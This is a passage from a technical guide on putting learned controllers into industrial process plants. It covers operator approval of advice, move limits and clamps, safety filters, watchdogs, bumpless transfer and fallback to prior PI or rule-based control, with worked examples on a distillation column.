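If refused advice has no effect, the saving over all 1,000 hours of the advisory trial is 3.35 percent. This is slightly more than closed-loop control would save, because the operators block most of the bad advice. An on-off test like Google's would also measure this saving, since it compares all hours when recommendations are on with all hours when they are off. Such a test gives a fair estimate of the saving from advisory mode, but not of what the same controller would save in closed loop.

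The accepted hours can also understate the saving from closed loop. If the advice saved 10 percent in disturbed hours instead of wasting 5 percent, the saving would be 5.3 percent in the accepted hours but 6 percent in closed loop, because operators would be refusing the most valuable advice.

Real operators probably do accept less advice during disturbances. Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control* reports that overwhelmed operators often switch controllers to manual. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) cites earlier research in which people preferred advice that matched their experience and tended to ignore advice that contradicted it. Both habits would leave the trial with the least evidence where the controller's advice differs most from what the operators would do.

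Engineers can correct part of the bias by calculating the saving separately for calm and disturbed hours, then weighting each by its share of all hours. In the example, this gives the correct 3 percent, but the result depends on the 50 accepted disturbed hours being typical of all 200. If operators accepted advice only in the mildest disturbances, the estimate for the other disturbed hours would still be too favorable.

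Operators face the same gap in their own experience. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker collects performance data only after choosing to act. Even a rational decision maker may then never learn how good the machine is and may overrule it indefinitely. The metallurgists at Bagdad partly avoided this by occasionally trying settings that looked questionable.

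### Approval without examination

The opposite failure is an operator who accepts every recommendation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested for this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults and listed the repairs, which the students carried out by hand, as in advisory mode. Another carried out the repairs itself once a student had confirmed them, as in operator-approved mode. A third gave only the diagnosis. Students relied on all three aids without checking them enough. Requiring operators to enter moves by hand therefore does not guarantee that they will think about them.

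In two earlier studies with similar simulations, 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most had not looked at the readings that would have exposed the error, which the researchers could tell because each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it. A plant can similarly log which trend displays an operator opened before approving a move. However, Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people looked at contradictory readings without taking them in.

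Refusal rates are the easiest warning sign to compute, but a rate near zero can mean either excellent advice or careless approval. Comparing crews that receive similar advice helps. If one crew refuses 8 percent of recommendations and another refuses none in three months, somebody should find out why.

Response times can also indicate whether operators check advice before approving it. If checking the temperature, feed and steam trends takes at least 15 seconds, an operator who approves in 2 seconds has not checked them, unless the trends were already on the screen. It is also suspicious if operators approve a change of 1 t/h as quickly as one of 0.1 t/h.

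The most direct way to test whether operators check the advice is to occasionally insert a wrong but plausible recommendation and record whether the operator refuses it. In operator-approved mode, the software can block the wrong value even if the operator approves it. In advisory mode, the operator could type the value straight into the DCS, so the team should run the test on a training simulator instead. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when.

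The test needs many repetitions. If a crew refuses all of 20 seeded recommendations, the team can say with 95 percent confidence only that the crew would accept fewer than about 14 percent of similar ones. Lowering that limit below 5 percent takes 59 refusals in a row.

The seeded errors also have to match the kind operators need to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an alarm system that sometimes missed faults, and told the others only that it could fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the alarms more carefully afterwards, but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A drill in which the controller gives no advice will therefore probably not teach operators to question a bad setpoint.

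### Whether to stay at this stage

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses a system called COMPAS to advise operators, who make the final decision, at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than one million operating scenarios and trained fast surrogate models on the results. For the production of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules, a dashboard recommends an efficient operating point within seconds. On November 16, 2026, Evonik reported about 6 percent less steam per unit of product in the first applications, and a long-term potential of 9 to 18 percent. The 6 percent reduction was achieved by operators using the software, so it doesn't show what the controller would save alone.

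Evonik is also starting with advice in Singapore, where it and Imubit plan to give operators and engineers open-loop recommendations while establishing performance baselines (GlobeNewswire, *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore*, 2026). Recording a baseline before operators change their habits is sensible, because they may keep using what they learned from the advice even when it is switched off.

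Keeping a learned controller in an advisory role permanently makes most sense when decisions are infrequent and people have information that the sensors lack. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for settings that change every few hours, or for cleaning a heater once a month. The plant also avoids giving the controller write access. If operators are good at spotting bad advice, as in the worked example, they add to the saving.

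The case for operator approval is much weaker when decisions come every few minutes. Checking each one carefully takes too much of a shift, as Google's operators found, and operators who check quickly end up approving changes routinely. The approval step then still delays each change but gives little protection. The plant also loses savings that depend on frequent small corrections, because operators round them away or skip them.

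A plant in that position can ask operators to approve a range instead of each move. On the column, an operator might allow the controller to keep the steam between 19.5 and 20.5 t/h for the next four hours. This is already closed-loop control, and the protection depends on how well the plant chose the range.

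## Move limits, clamps and operating envelopes

Once operators approve a range instead of each move, a small program called the limiter has to keep the learned controller inside that range. It shortens moves that are too large, keeps the setpoint between fixed bounds, and lets the controller act only in conditions the plant has cleared it for. On the example column, these limits stop even an unstable controller from shifting the temperature by more than 1 °C, but on a tank, the same kind of limit could let the level rise until the tank overflowed.

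### The limiter step by step

Every 5 minutes, the limiter on the example column does the following:

1. Read the steam setpoint that the learned controller requests and the setpoint now in force.
2. If the difference is larger than the move limit, shorten the move to the limit.
3. If the result is outside the clamp, replace it with the nearest bound.
4. Check that the plant is inside the operating envelope. If it is not, stop here and start the fallback.
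5. Write the result to the steam-flow loop.
6. Send the written value back to the learned controller.

Steps 2 and 3 are two lines of arithmetic. If r is the move limit and L and H are the lower and upper bounds, then

v = u_old + min(r, max(−r, u_requested − u_old))

u_new = min(H, max(L, v))

Suppose the steam is at 20.2 t/h, the move limit is 0.1 t/h and the clamp runs from 19.5 to 20.5. A request for 20.8 becomes 20.3. If the controller keeps requesting 20.8, the steam reaches 20.5 two cycles later and stays there.

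The order of steps 2 and 3 matters when the controller takes over. If an operator has left the steam at 21.0, the clamp immediately moves it to 20.5, a jump of five times the move limit. Reversing the steps would avoid the jump but leave the steam outside the clamp for several cycles. It is simpler to hand over control only when the steam is already inside the clamp.

MPC software has long had both move limits and clamps. For example, APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning*, a university course page, lists a maximum move per cycle and a lower bound among the settings for a manipulated variable. There, the limits are part of the controller they restrict. A learned controller needs a second set in the plant's own control system, because a software fault, an update or an intruder could remove the first. These limits take only two lines of arithmetic, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly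 than a neural network, and operators can tighten them without calling the vendor.

Google used two sets of limits in its data centers. According to Gamble and Gao, the AI system in the cloud checked its actions against a list of constraints from the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own. The first set is useful even with the second in place, because a controller that includes the limits in its calculations can plan moves that the local system will not cut.

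*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes hard safety (meeting the constraints at every time step) from statistical safety (meeting them on average), and concludes that process plants typically need hard safety. A penalty in the reward cannot guarantee hard safety. A clamp can guarantee it for the steam setpoint, but whether this also keeps the temperature within its limits depends on the process.

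### When the controller does not learn that its move was cut

Suppose the learned controller changes its steam request by 0.05 t/h per cycle for each degree of error, much like the integral part of a PI controller. Without extra steam, colder feed would lower the column temperature by 3 °C. The steam rises to the clamp at 20.5 t/h and recovers 1 °C, so the column stays 2 °C too cold. If the controller adds each change to its previous request, the request climbs by 0.1 t/h every 5 minutes and reaches 22.9 t/h after two hours.

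When the feed returns to normal, the column warms to 1 °C above target. The steam setting does not change until the controller's request falls back to 20.5, which takes about five hours. Control engineers call this windup. A controller that calculates each move from the last written value starts cutting the steam as soon as the temperature passes the target.

A neural policy without an integral term can have a similar problem if past steam setpoints are among its inputs. If the software gives it the requested 22 t/h as an input when the column receives only 20.5, the inputs imply that 4 °C of warming is still to come instead of 1 °C. Retraining on the requested values also gives a wrong model. If the policy requests 0.8 t/h more steam but the column receives only 0.5 more, the temperature rises by 1 °C, and the model learns a gain of 1.25 °C per t/h instead of 2.

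The written setpoint may not be enough either, because the steam flow can fall short of it when the valve sticks or is fully open. McMillan's *Model Predictive Control* describes a remedy for PID controllers called external reset feedback. The controller receives the actual valve position or the inner loop's measured flow, which keeps its output from changing faster than the valve or flow can respond. A limiter can similarly return the measured steam flow to the learned controller along with the setpoint.

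In the chiller project, the building management system could change an action before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues also report that the software between the learned controller and the equipment changed several times during the experiments. Such a change can alter the effect of an action even if the controller stays the same.

### What the limits guarantee on the column

If the steam flow is clamped to within 0.5 t/h of 20 t/h, it can shift the column temperature by at most 1 °C in either direction. In each cycle, 0.779 of the deviation due to steam carries over, and the steam adds at most 0.442 × 0.5 = 0.221 °C. A deviation of 1 °C or less is therefore followed by one of at most 0.779 + 0.221 = 1 °C, whatever the controller requests.

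The limit holds for the controller with a gain of 3. Its temperature swings would double in size every 25 minutes without the clamp, which stops their growth at about 0.3 °C either side of normal. The steam then cycles between its bounds roughly every 26 minutes.

With a move limit of 0.1 t/h per 5 minutes, steam flow takes at least five moves, or 25 minutes, to get from the center of the band to the clamp. This gives an operator a chance to notice a bad run of moves before it has its full effect. The table shows what happens as the plant widens the clamp.

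| Clamp either side of 20 t/h | Largest effect of steam on temperature | Time from center to clamp with the move limit | Swing at a gain of 3 without the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 t/h | 1 °C | 25 minutes | 0.3 °C |
| 1 t/h | 2 °C | 50 minutes | 0.6 °C |
| 2 t/h | 4 °C | 100 minutes | 1.1 °C |

These figures cover only the effect of the steam. If the feed cools the column by 3 °C, the temperature can end up 2 to 4 °C too low with the narrowest clamp. The figures also assume a process gain of 2 °C per t/h. If the gain rises to 2.3 °C per t/h, the same clamp allows the steam to move the temperature by 1.15 °C in either direction instead of 1 °C.

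### Where the guarantee fails

Unlike the temperature of a column with steady steam, which settles at a new value, the level in a tank keeps changing as long as inflow and outflow differ. If a tank has a cross-section of 10 square meters and the clamp lets the controller set the outflow 0.5 cubic meters per hour too low, the level can rise 5 cm every hour, or 1.2 m in a day, while the controller stays within its clamp.

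Darby and colleagues describe levels as integrating variables, which are harder to keep within bounds during open-loop plant tests. In one arrangement they describe, the level loop stays in the DCS and the MPC controller changes only its setpoint. A clamp on the setpoint then bounds the level, as long as the loop works. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials moves valves directly to hold a level, so a clamp on those valves alone would probably not have kept the level within bounds.

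When several variables are clamped separately, their combined effect can be larger than any one clamp allows. Suppose the example column also has a reflux flow, liquid that returns to the top and cools the column by 1.5 °C per t/h. With a clamp of 0.5 t/h on each flow, the steam can shift the temperature by 1 °C and the reflux by 0.75 °C. If both shift it in the same direction, the total change is 1.75 °C.

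A limiter can also spoil a combined move by cutting only one part of it. To separate the products better without changing the temperature, the controller might request 0.3 t/h more steam and 0.4 t/h more reflux. If a move limit cuts the steam increase to 0.1 t/h but allows the full reflux increase, the column cools by 0.4 °C. Reducing both moves by the same factor is better. Such paired moves are common in distillation, where Darby and colleagues note that both flows have to change a lot to alter the separation significantly.

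Move limits also slow the response to disturbances. Suppose colder feed would lower the temperature by 1 °C, and the controller immediately requests the 0.5 t/h move that compensates for it. If the limiter allows the full move at once, the temperature falls by at most 0.22 °C. If it allows only 0.1 t/h per cycle, the temperature falls by up to 0.40 °C. The delay could do more harm in a process that reacts faster.

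Limits can be too tight for any controller to recover the plant, as with the 3 °C disturbance, and someone else then has to intervene. The limits need not be symmetric. If overheating is the main danger, they can let the controller cut steam by up to 0.3 t/h per cycle but raise it by only 0.1 t/h.

### Drawing the operating envelope

The operating envelope is a list of conditions that must all hold while the learned controller is controlling the process. For the column, the list might require a feed rate between 95 and 110 percent of normal, recent temperature readings, a steam-flow loop in automatic mode, and a steam valve that is not close to fully open or fully closed. The valve condition is needed because, as Darby and colleagues explain, when a valve saturates, its loop no longer controls anything, and the model becomes wrong for every variable that depends on that loop.

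Stability determines some of the bounds. If the process gain rises in inverse proportion to the feed, the controller with a gain of 2 becomes unstable at about 88 percent of normal feed, so a lower bound of 95 percent leaves some margin. The plant should also use slightly different bounds for entering and leaving the envelope, so that a feed rate hovering around 95 percent does not repeatedly switch the controller on and off.

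Historical data can supply other bounds, but the minimum and maximum of each variable are not enough. A year of records may include high feed rates and very cold days but no very cold day with a high feed rate. An envelope built from each variable's range separately would allow that combination, although the controller had no data for it.

A simulator can help find where a controller fails. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests trained policies on a simulated papermaking plant with varying sensor noise, delays and drift. Each run gets a score that falls when the policy breaks limits often, does badly in its worst cases or takes long to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A statistical model estimates where the score crosses 0.8, and the next simulations concentrate on that boundary, especially where the plant is likely to operate. The method used 152 simulation runs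 per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for other methods.

The method then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains, in which case PID or MPC stays in control. Across the papermaking plant and the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. Both figures depend on a mix, specified in advance, of 70 percent normal and 30 percent stressful conditions. Jang and colleagues make one decision for each policy, but a plant could also use the map of failures to set the operating envelope. If a policy fails only with long delays, the plant can approve it and switch it off when delays grow long.

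### Safety filters

A fixed clamp allows the same moves in calm conditions as it does close to a limit, whereas a safety filter checks each requested move against the plant's current state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a plant can be within its limits now and still be unable to stay there. For instance, the tank's level might be 3 cm below its limit while inflow exceeds outflow by 2 cubic meters per hour. If the outlet needs 20 minutes to open far enough, the level will rise another 3.3 cm and pass the limit whatever the controller does.

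The chiller controller used a fairly simple filter, which removed actions that might break a limit. For each candidate action, 10 neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value of each limited sensor over the next 15 minutes. An action passed an upper limit only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the mean of the predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The team set α to 1. With a limit of 45°F, a mean of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the action fails because the sum is 45.1. A wide disagreement between the networks therefore keeps the plant further from its limit.

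The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction if they all learned it from the same data. In the live tests by Luo and colleagues, the learned controller stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) tighten each limit by a margin called a backoff. They estimate from simulated batches how often the controller breaks the original limits, then adjust the backoffs until it meets them all with the desired probability. The finished controller does not need a process model while it runs, but the probability is only as reliable as the simulator.

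A control barrier function b(x) measures how far the plant is from the edge of a safe region and is positive inside it. In its simplest form, the filter changes the requested move as little as possible while ensuring that

b(x[k+1]) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x[k])

where γ is between 0 and 1. For the tank, b can be the distance between the level and its upper limit. If γ is 0.1 and the level is 20 cm below the limit, it may rise by 2 cm in the next 5 minutes, which allows a net inflow of 2.4 cubic meters per hour. At 5 cm below the limit, only 0.6 is allowed.

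A barrier function for the column cannot use temperature alone, because the steam setpoint chosen now does not affect the next reading. It must also account for the steam already on its way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding a valid function as the main difficulty when the inputs are bounded. Clamps and move limits are such bounds, so engineers must include them in the design. For example, a barrier for the tank is invalid if it relies on the outlet opening faster than its move limit allows.

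Another option is to learn the barrier function from data. Tabbara (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, trains a filter to keep the system away from unsafe states and from states unlike the training data, where the filter would be unreliable.

A predictive safety filter uses a model to check beyond the next move. It searches for a sequence of moves that starts as close as possible to the requested one, keeps every prediction within limits, and ends in a small region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If the requested move can start such a sequence, the filter lets it through unchanged. If the model and limits are linear, the filter can run this search as a quadratic program, the kind of optimization MPC already uses.

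*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to learn a predictive filter without an explicit model. The safety certificate does not yet cover uncertainty about the system, and the paper leaves tests on real equipment to future work.

| Filter | Model it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint filtering with a margin | Predictions of the limited measurements and their uncertainty | Limits on moves always hold; limits on measurements hold if the predictions are right |
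| Control barrier function | A one-step model and a valid barrier function | The plant stays in the safe region if the model is right |
| Predictive safety filter | A model for the whole look-ahead period and a safe end region | Limits hold at all future steps if the model is right |

Robust versions of the last two allow for a bounded model error but restrict the controller more. Schoellig and colleagues also describe Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the largest safe region in advance on a grid of plant states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and five need 10 billion.

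### A simulated distillation column with a gate

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests a related check on a simulated distillation column with 82 state variables. A language model proposes new composition setpoints every 5 minutes. For each proposal, a program called the gate copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks the result against nine limits. If the copy breaks any of them, the gate keeps the last accepted setpoints.

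In 6 of 10 runs without the gate at one operating point, the language model took the column's drifting state as its new target, and the products went far off specification. The gate cut the 95th percentile of the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. But it let the first steps of the drift through because each looked harmless over 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted setpoints had drifted too. In one case it also blocked the language model's move back toward the specification, because the copy predicted a negative flow.

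The gate checked only whether the process would stay within limits for the next 30 minutes. On the example column, only 71 percent of a move's effect appears in that time. A predictive safety filter would have required a safe way to continue from each new state.

The specified purity of the top product was 0.99, and so was the upper safety limit. Ordinary control sometimes settled very slightly above 0.99, and this overlap caused 534 of the gate's 590 blocks. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the specified setpoints and replaced them with identical ones. At an operating point with low feed, all 50 runs ended in the first cycle because the gate had no earlier accepted setpoint to fall back on. A limit should therefore leave room for normal variation around the target, and the limiter needs a safe value to use before it has accepted any request.

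### Starting narrow and widening later

When Google gave its learned controller direct control of data-center cooling, it restricted the controller to a narrower operating regime, which Gamble and Gao describe as trading some energy savings for safety and reliability. They expected to widen the boundaries as the technology matured, but did not report what the boundaries were or how much energy savings the restriction gave up. They attribute the rise in savings from 12 to about 30 percent to more training data, so it is not evidence for wider boundaries.

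Limits restrict how far a controller can go, but it can still use unexpected strategies within them. Even in the narrower regime, one of Google's operators was amazed that the system used winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which saved energy.

A plant can also limit a learned controller's authority by leaving some decisions to the existing control system. The chiller controller's model looked only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in 2 hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used rules to choose the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the learned controller. They also kept it from controlling the order in which chillers started, because that decision had effects over several weeks.

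Narrow limits can make a bad controller look acceptable. With the clamp alone, the column controller with a gain of 3 causes swings of 0.3 °C. If the plant also limits moves to 0.1 t/h, the swings shrink to about 0.1 °C and take about 40 minutes each. Ordinary measurement noise could hide them. The steam stays within about 0.2 t/h of normal and never reaches the clamp, so widening the clamp from 0.5 to 2 t/h changes nothing. Engineers may conclude that the controller is ready for more authority. If they then raise the move limit to 1 t/h, the swings grow to about 1 °C.

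Engineers could have seen the problem in the limiter's log. In this cycle, the move limit cuts almost every request, first in one direction and then in the other. A stable controller in calm conditions should rarely reach the limit. Engineers should therefore record the requests as well as the written values. They should also widen the clamp and the move limit separately, so they can tell which one had been hiding the swings.

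Time in service doesn't show whether a controller is held at its limits, because it could run all month either way. In *Model Predictive Control*, Darby says many MPC controllers are on more than 90 percent of the time and recommends also measuring how long each manipulated variable spends at its limits. He also reports a trend towards letting operators change fewer limits. Operators who can't tighten the limits on a badly performing controller switch it off instead, which forces someone to fix it.

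## Bumpless transfer, watchdogs and the return to prior control

When the example column leaves its operating envelope, the limiter stops passing on the learned controller's requests, and the PI temperature controller that previously chose the steam setpoint has to do so again. It should take over quickly and without a jump in the steam flow, and it has to be able to handle the column in whatever state the learned controller left it.

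### What triggers a handback

| Trigger | Example on the column | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Operator command | The operator presses a button because the steam is swinging | The button has to work even if the learned controller's software has frozen |
| Lost heartbeat | The learned controller's server crashes | The last setpoint stays in force until something notices |
| Stale or bad measurement | The temperature reading stops changing | The PI controller uses the same reading |
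| Broken constraint | The column gets hotter than its limit | The PI controller starts from a bad state |
| No feasible action | Two rules together forbid every setpoint | The software is healthy, so its heartbeat continues |
| Departure from the operating envelope | The feed falls below 95 percent of normal | The feed may hover around the bound |

A measurement can be too old to use even if its value looks normal. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric* (Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory system in which every reading carries a time stamp and a quality flag, and the control loop must never act on data more than about two seconds old. A column that takes almost two hours to settle can tolerate older data. In the chiller project, Luo and colleagues filled small gaps with a sensor's recent readings, so a single missing value did not have to end AI control. A stuck sensor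 is harder to catch because its readings keep arriving on time, so the software has to check whether the value ever changes.

### How long a dead controller's setpoint lasts

A watchdog for the column could use a counter in the DCS. The learned controller adds one to the counter each time it finishes a calculation. The DCS checks the counter every 5 minutes and removes the learned controller after two checks in a row without a change.

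Suppose the learned controller writes 20.5 t/h at 10:00 and crashes a moment later. If the DCS checks just after each write is due, it finds no change at 10:05 and 10:10, so that setpoint stays in force for 10 minutes. If it checks just before each write is due, the check shortly before 10:05 still finds the change from 10:00, and the second miss comes shortly before 10:15, after almost 15 minutes. If 20.0 t/h was the right setting, the extra steam warms the column by about 0.5 °C, half the warming it would eventually cause.

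Removing the controller after a single late answer would save 5 minutes but cause more false trips. If 1 percent of answers are late, a controller that makes 288 moves a day would be removed about three times a day. Two late answers in a row would occur about once in 35 days if late answers are independent. They often aren't, because one slow database query can delay several.

The heartbeat counter should increase only after a new calculation from fresh measurements. If a separate routine increases it, the heartbeat can continue while the calculation hangs. The watchdog should not depend on the system it monitors. *Flexible Development of Dependability Services* (2019) describes the traditional solution in energy automation, a dedicated hardware device. If the automation system cannot recover in time, the device disconnects the system, forces its outputs to a predefined secure state and signals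 the operator.

### Mode shedding

Many control systems have a watchdog built into the loops themselves. In remote cascade mode, a loop takes its setpoint from an outside computer. In remote output mode, the computer sets the loop's output, for example a valve position. If the computer stops renewing the value, the loop "sheds" to another mode. Yokogawa's *Mode shedding upon computer failure*, part of a user manual, lists the options. For the column's steam-flow loop, they would work like this:

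- **Cascade:** The loop takes its setpoint from the PI temperature controller, which is the return to prior control.
- **Automatic:** The loop holds a fixed steam flow until an operator changes it.
- **Manual:** The valve stays where it is, and the steam flow varies with the steam pressure.

Each option has a "normal return" and a "no return" version. Normal return leaves the loop's target mode unchanged, so the loop can go back to the learned controller when the signal recovers. No return also changes the target mode, so someone has to select the learned controller again.

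The details of shedding are easy to miss. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a discussion on a user forum for Emerson's DeltaV control system, one contributor explains that shedding works only if the shed time is greater than zero. The person who asked, who maintained the system alone at that site, had not known the function existed. The contributor also writes that a loop sheds if the value is not *changed* in time, whereas Yokogawa writes *renewed*. A learned controller that correctly requests 20.5 t/h all afternoon would lose control under the first rule but not the second, so engineers should find out which rule their system follows.

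### Bumpless transfer

Let e be the target temperature minus the measured one. With settings that fit the PI moves in the earlier shadow log, the PI controller computes

u[k] = 20 + 0.6 e[k] + I[k]

I[k] = I[k−1] + 0.3 e[k]

where u is the steam setpoint in t/h and I is the integral term.

Suppose the PI controller last ran yesterday and stopped with a steam flow of 19.6 t/h. Today the feed is colder, and the learned controller is holding the column on target with 21.0 t/h. If the PI controller resumes with yesterday's integral term, the steam flow drops by 1.4 t/h, which would lower the temperature by 2.8 °C if left uncorrected. The PI controller corrects the drop, but because of the dead time the column still gets about 1.2 °C too cold within 20 minutes.

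Letting the PI controller calculate freely while on standby can be worse, because its integral term winds up. If the learned controller leaves a lasting error of 0.5 °C, the term grows by 1.8 t/h every hour.

The solution is to reset the integral term in every cycle that the PI controller spends waiting:

I[k] = u_in force − 20 − 0.6 e[k]

If 21.0 t/h is in force and the column is 0.2 °C too cold, the integral term comes to 0.88 t/h, and the PI output is 20 + 0.12 + 0.88 = 21.0 t/h. If the PI controller takes over in the next cycle with the same error, it writes 21.06 t/h, an ordinary correction.

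Control systems often handle bumpless transfer automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID instruction that calculates the integral term backwards from the current value. The course page *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* presents another approach, the velocity form of the PI equation, which computes only the change in output and adds it to the previous output. If the software uses the current steam setpoint as the previous output, there is no old value to jump to.

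In *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer*, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that most people at the plants he discusses also expect a "bumpless" switch to automatic to move the loop's setpoint to the present measurement. This is undesirable when a PI controller takes over from a learned controller. If the learned controller has let the column get 2 °C too cold, the PI controller would take over smoothly but hold it there.

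### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Works well if | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The interruption is short and the value was good | Conditions change, or the value was the problem |
| Return to automatic prior control | Its sensors, valves and tuning are sound | The fault is in a sensor or valve that both controllers use |
| Ramp to a safe value | One setting is acceptable in all conditions | The right setting depends on feed or weather |
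| Hand over to the operator | The process is slow and the operator is free | The operator is busy or does not notice |

Holding the last value nearly destroyed a fired heater in an incident that involved no learned controller. *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), John Rezabek's column in *Control*, describes a plant start-up in which the heater's temperature reading went above its configured range. By default, the loop switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody noticed in the busy start-up. Rezabek explains that some newer devices flag a reading beyond the configured range as uncertain even when it is accurate, and that PID loops by default do not accept uncertain readings. Replacing an old transmitter can therefore change when a loop falls back to manual.

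The best fallback depends on the trigger. If the learned controller's server crashes, the PI controller can take over. If the temperature sensor fails, the PI controller cannot work either. The DCS could then lower the steam from 21.0 to 20.0 t/h in steps of 0.1 over 50 minutes, while an alarm calls the operator. Some systems let engineers choose the fallback for each fault. For a failed output, Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes options to hold the last output or use a preset one, and to keep the loop in that state until somebody resets it.

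Safe values are often wasteful. According to Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024), by default a building controller that receives nothing from the central system for 15 minutes treats the rooms as occupied. This may heat or cool an empty building, but it avoids leaving occupants uncomfortable.

A controller that plans ahead can also leave its planned moves as a fallback. In *Set-Estimation based Networked Model Predictive Control for Energy Management of Faulty Microgrids* (2021), each local unit stores the latest sequence of planned moves. If the connection fails, the unit carries out the rest of the sequence and then holds the final value. A learned controller built like MPC could store such a plan in the DCS, but a reinforcement learning policy usually outputs only the next move.

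### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a software architecture for process control, then about 20 years old. An advanced controller runs the plant, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers have to verify the baseline controller and the decision module, but not the advanced controller.

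The decision module rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts all others without judging whether they are good, as Lui Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

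*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over from that state and keep the plant within its limits. A common switching rule adds a margin for how far the plant can move before the next check. In the tank from the previous section, the level rises 3.3 cm during the 20 minutes that the outlet needs to open far enough, and up to 1.7 cm in the 5 minutes before the next check. The baseline controller therefore has to take over at least 5 cm below the limit. If a watchdog can take 15 minutes to detect a dead controller, the level can rise 5 cm before the outlet even starts to open, so the margin has to be 8.3 cm.

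Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch. On the column, both should therefore run in the DCS rather than on the learned controller's server.

Few plants can prove that their prior control would recover from every permitted state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In one case study, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Such checks need a reliable model of the plant, which a team with only closed-loop records may not have.

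### Google's data centers and the chiller project

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the AI that controls Google's data-center cooling. Two of them screen actions in advance: the double check against constraints, and a rule that discards actions in which the AI has low confidence. The other six deal with trouble during operation:

- The system continuously monitors whether the AI violates the safety constraints.
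- If it does, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during the switch.
- The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site communicate constantly.
- Rules and heuristics serve as a backup when the system leaves AI control.
- Human override is always available and takes precedence over the AI.

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or report how often the system switched to it. Constant communication matters at Google because the AI runs in the cloud. In the factory system that Gu and colleagues describe, the controllers run on site and the cloud receives only a copy of the data, so losing the outside connection does not interrupt control.

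In the chiller project, the existing rules controlled the plant by default. The building management system accepted the learned controller's recommendations only after its operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Trane and the DeepMind team could also switch the learned controller off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again to resume AI control. Removing the learned controller was therefore easier than restoring it, which is sensible because a needless removal wastes some energy, while a mistaken return can repeat the fault.

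The two controllers alternated daily for about three months at each site, so control returned to the rule-based controller roughly 40 times. These were planned changes between working controllers, so they tested the transfer but not fault detection. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change from their energy comparison to keep one controller's lingering effects from counting towards the other's results.

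### Whether prior control can cope

Trane's chiller rules were in unusually good condition because they had been tuned as part of preparing the buildings for AI. The tuning of a PI controller that has been on standby for two years may not reflect changes in the column over that time. If the fallback is an older MPC controller, its model also becomes outdated. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* lists changes in process dynamics among the main reasons such controllers deteriorate, along with PID loops and valves whose performance nobody can assess.

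The prior control can still perform better than the learned controller. In a three-day live trial on the factory heating network, Lademann and colleagues measured a deviation in heat supply of 3.5 K under the learned controller and 1.1 K under the prior rules. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller had performed slightly better than the rules, with a deviation of 0.9 K against 1.1 K.

The same trial shows how a learned controller can leave the plant in a state that rarely occurs under prior control. The controller used the active heat storage constantly and never ran the second combined heat and power unit. If it had failed, the rule-based control would have had to take over with the storage in whatever condition it was in, and might have had to start a unit that had been idle throughout the trial.

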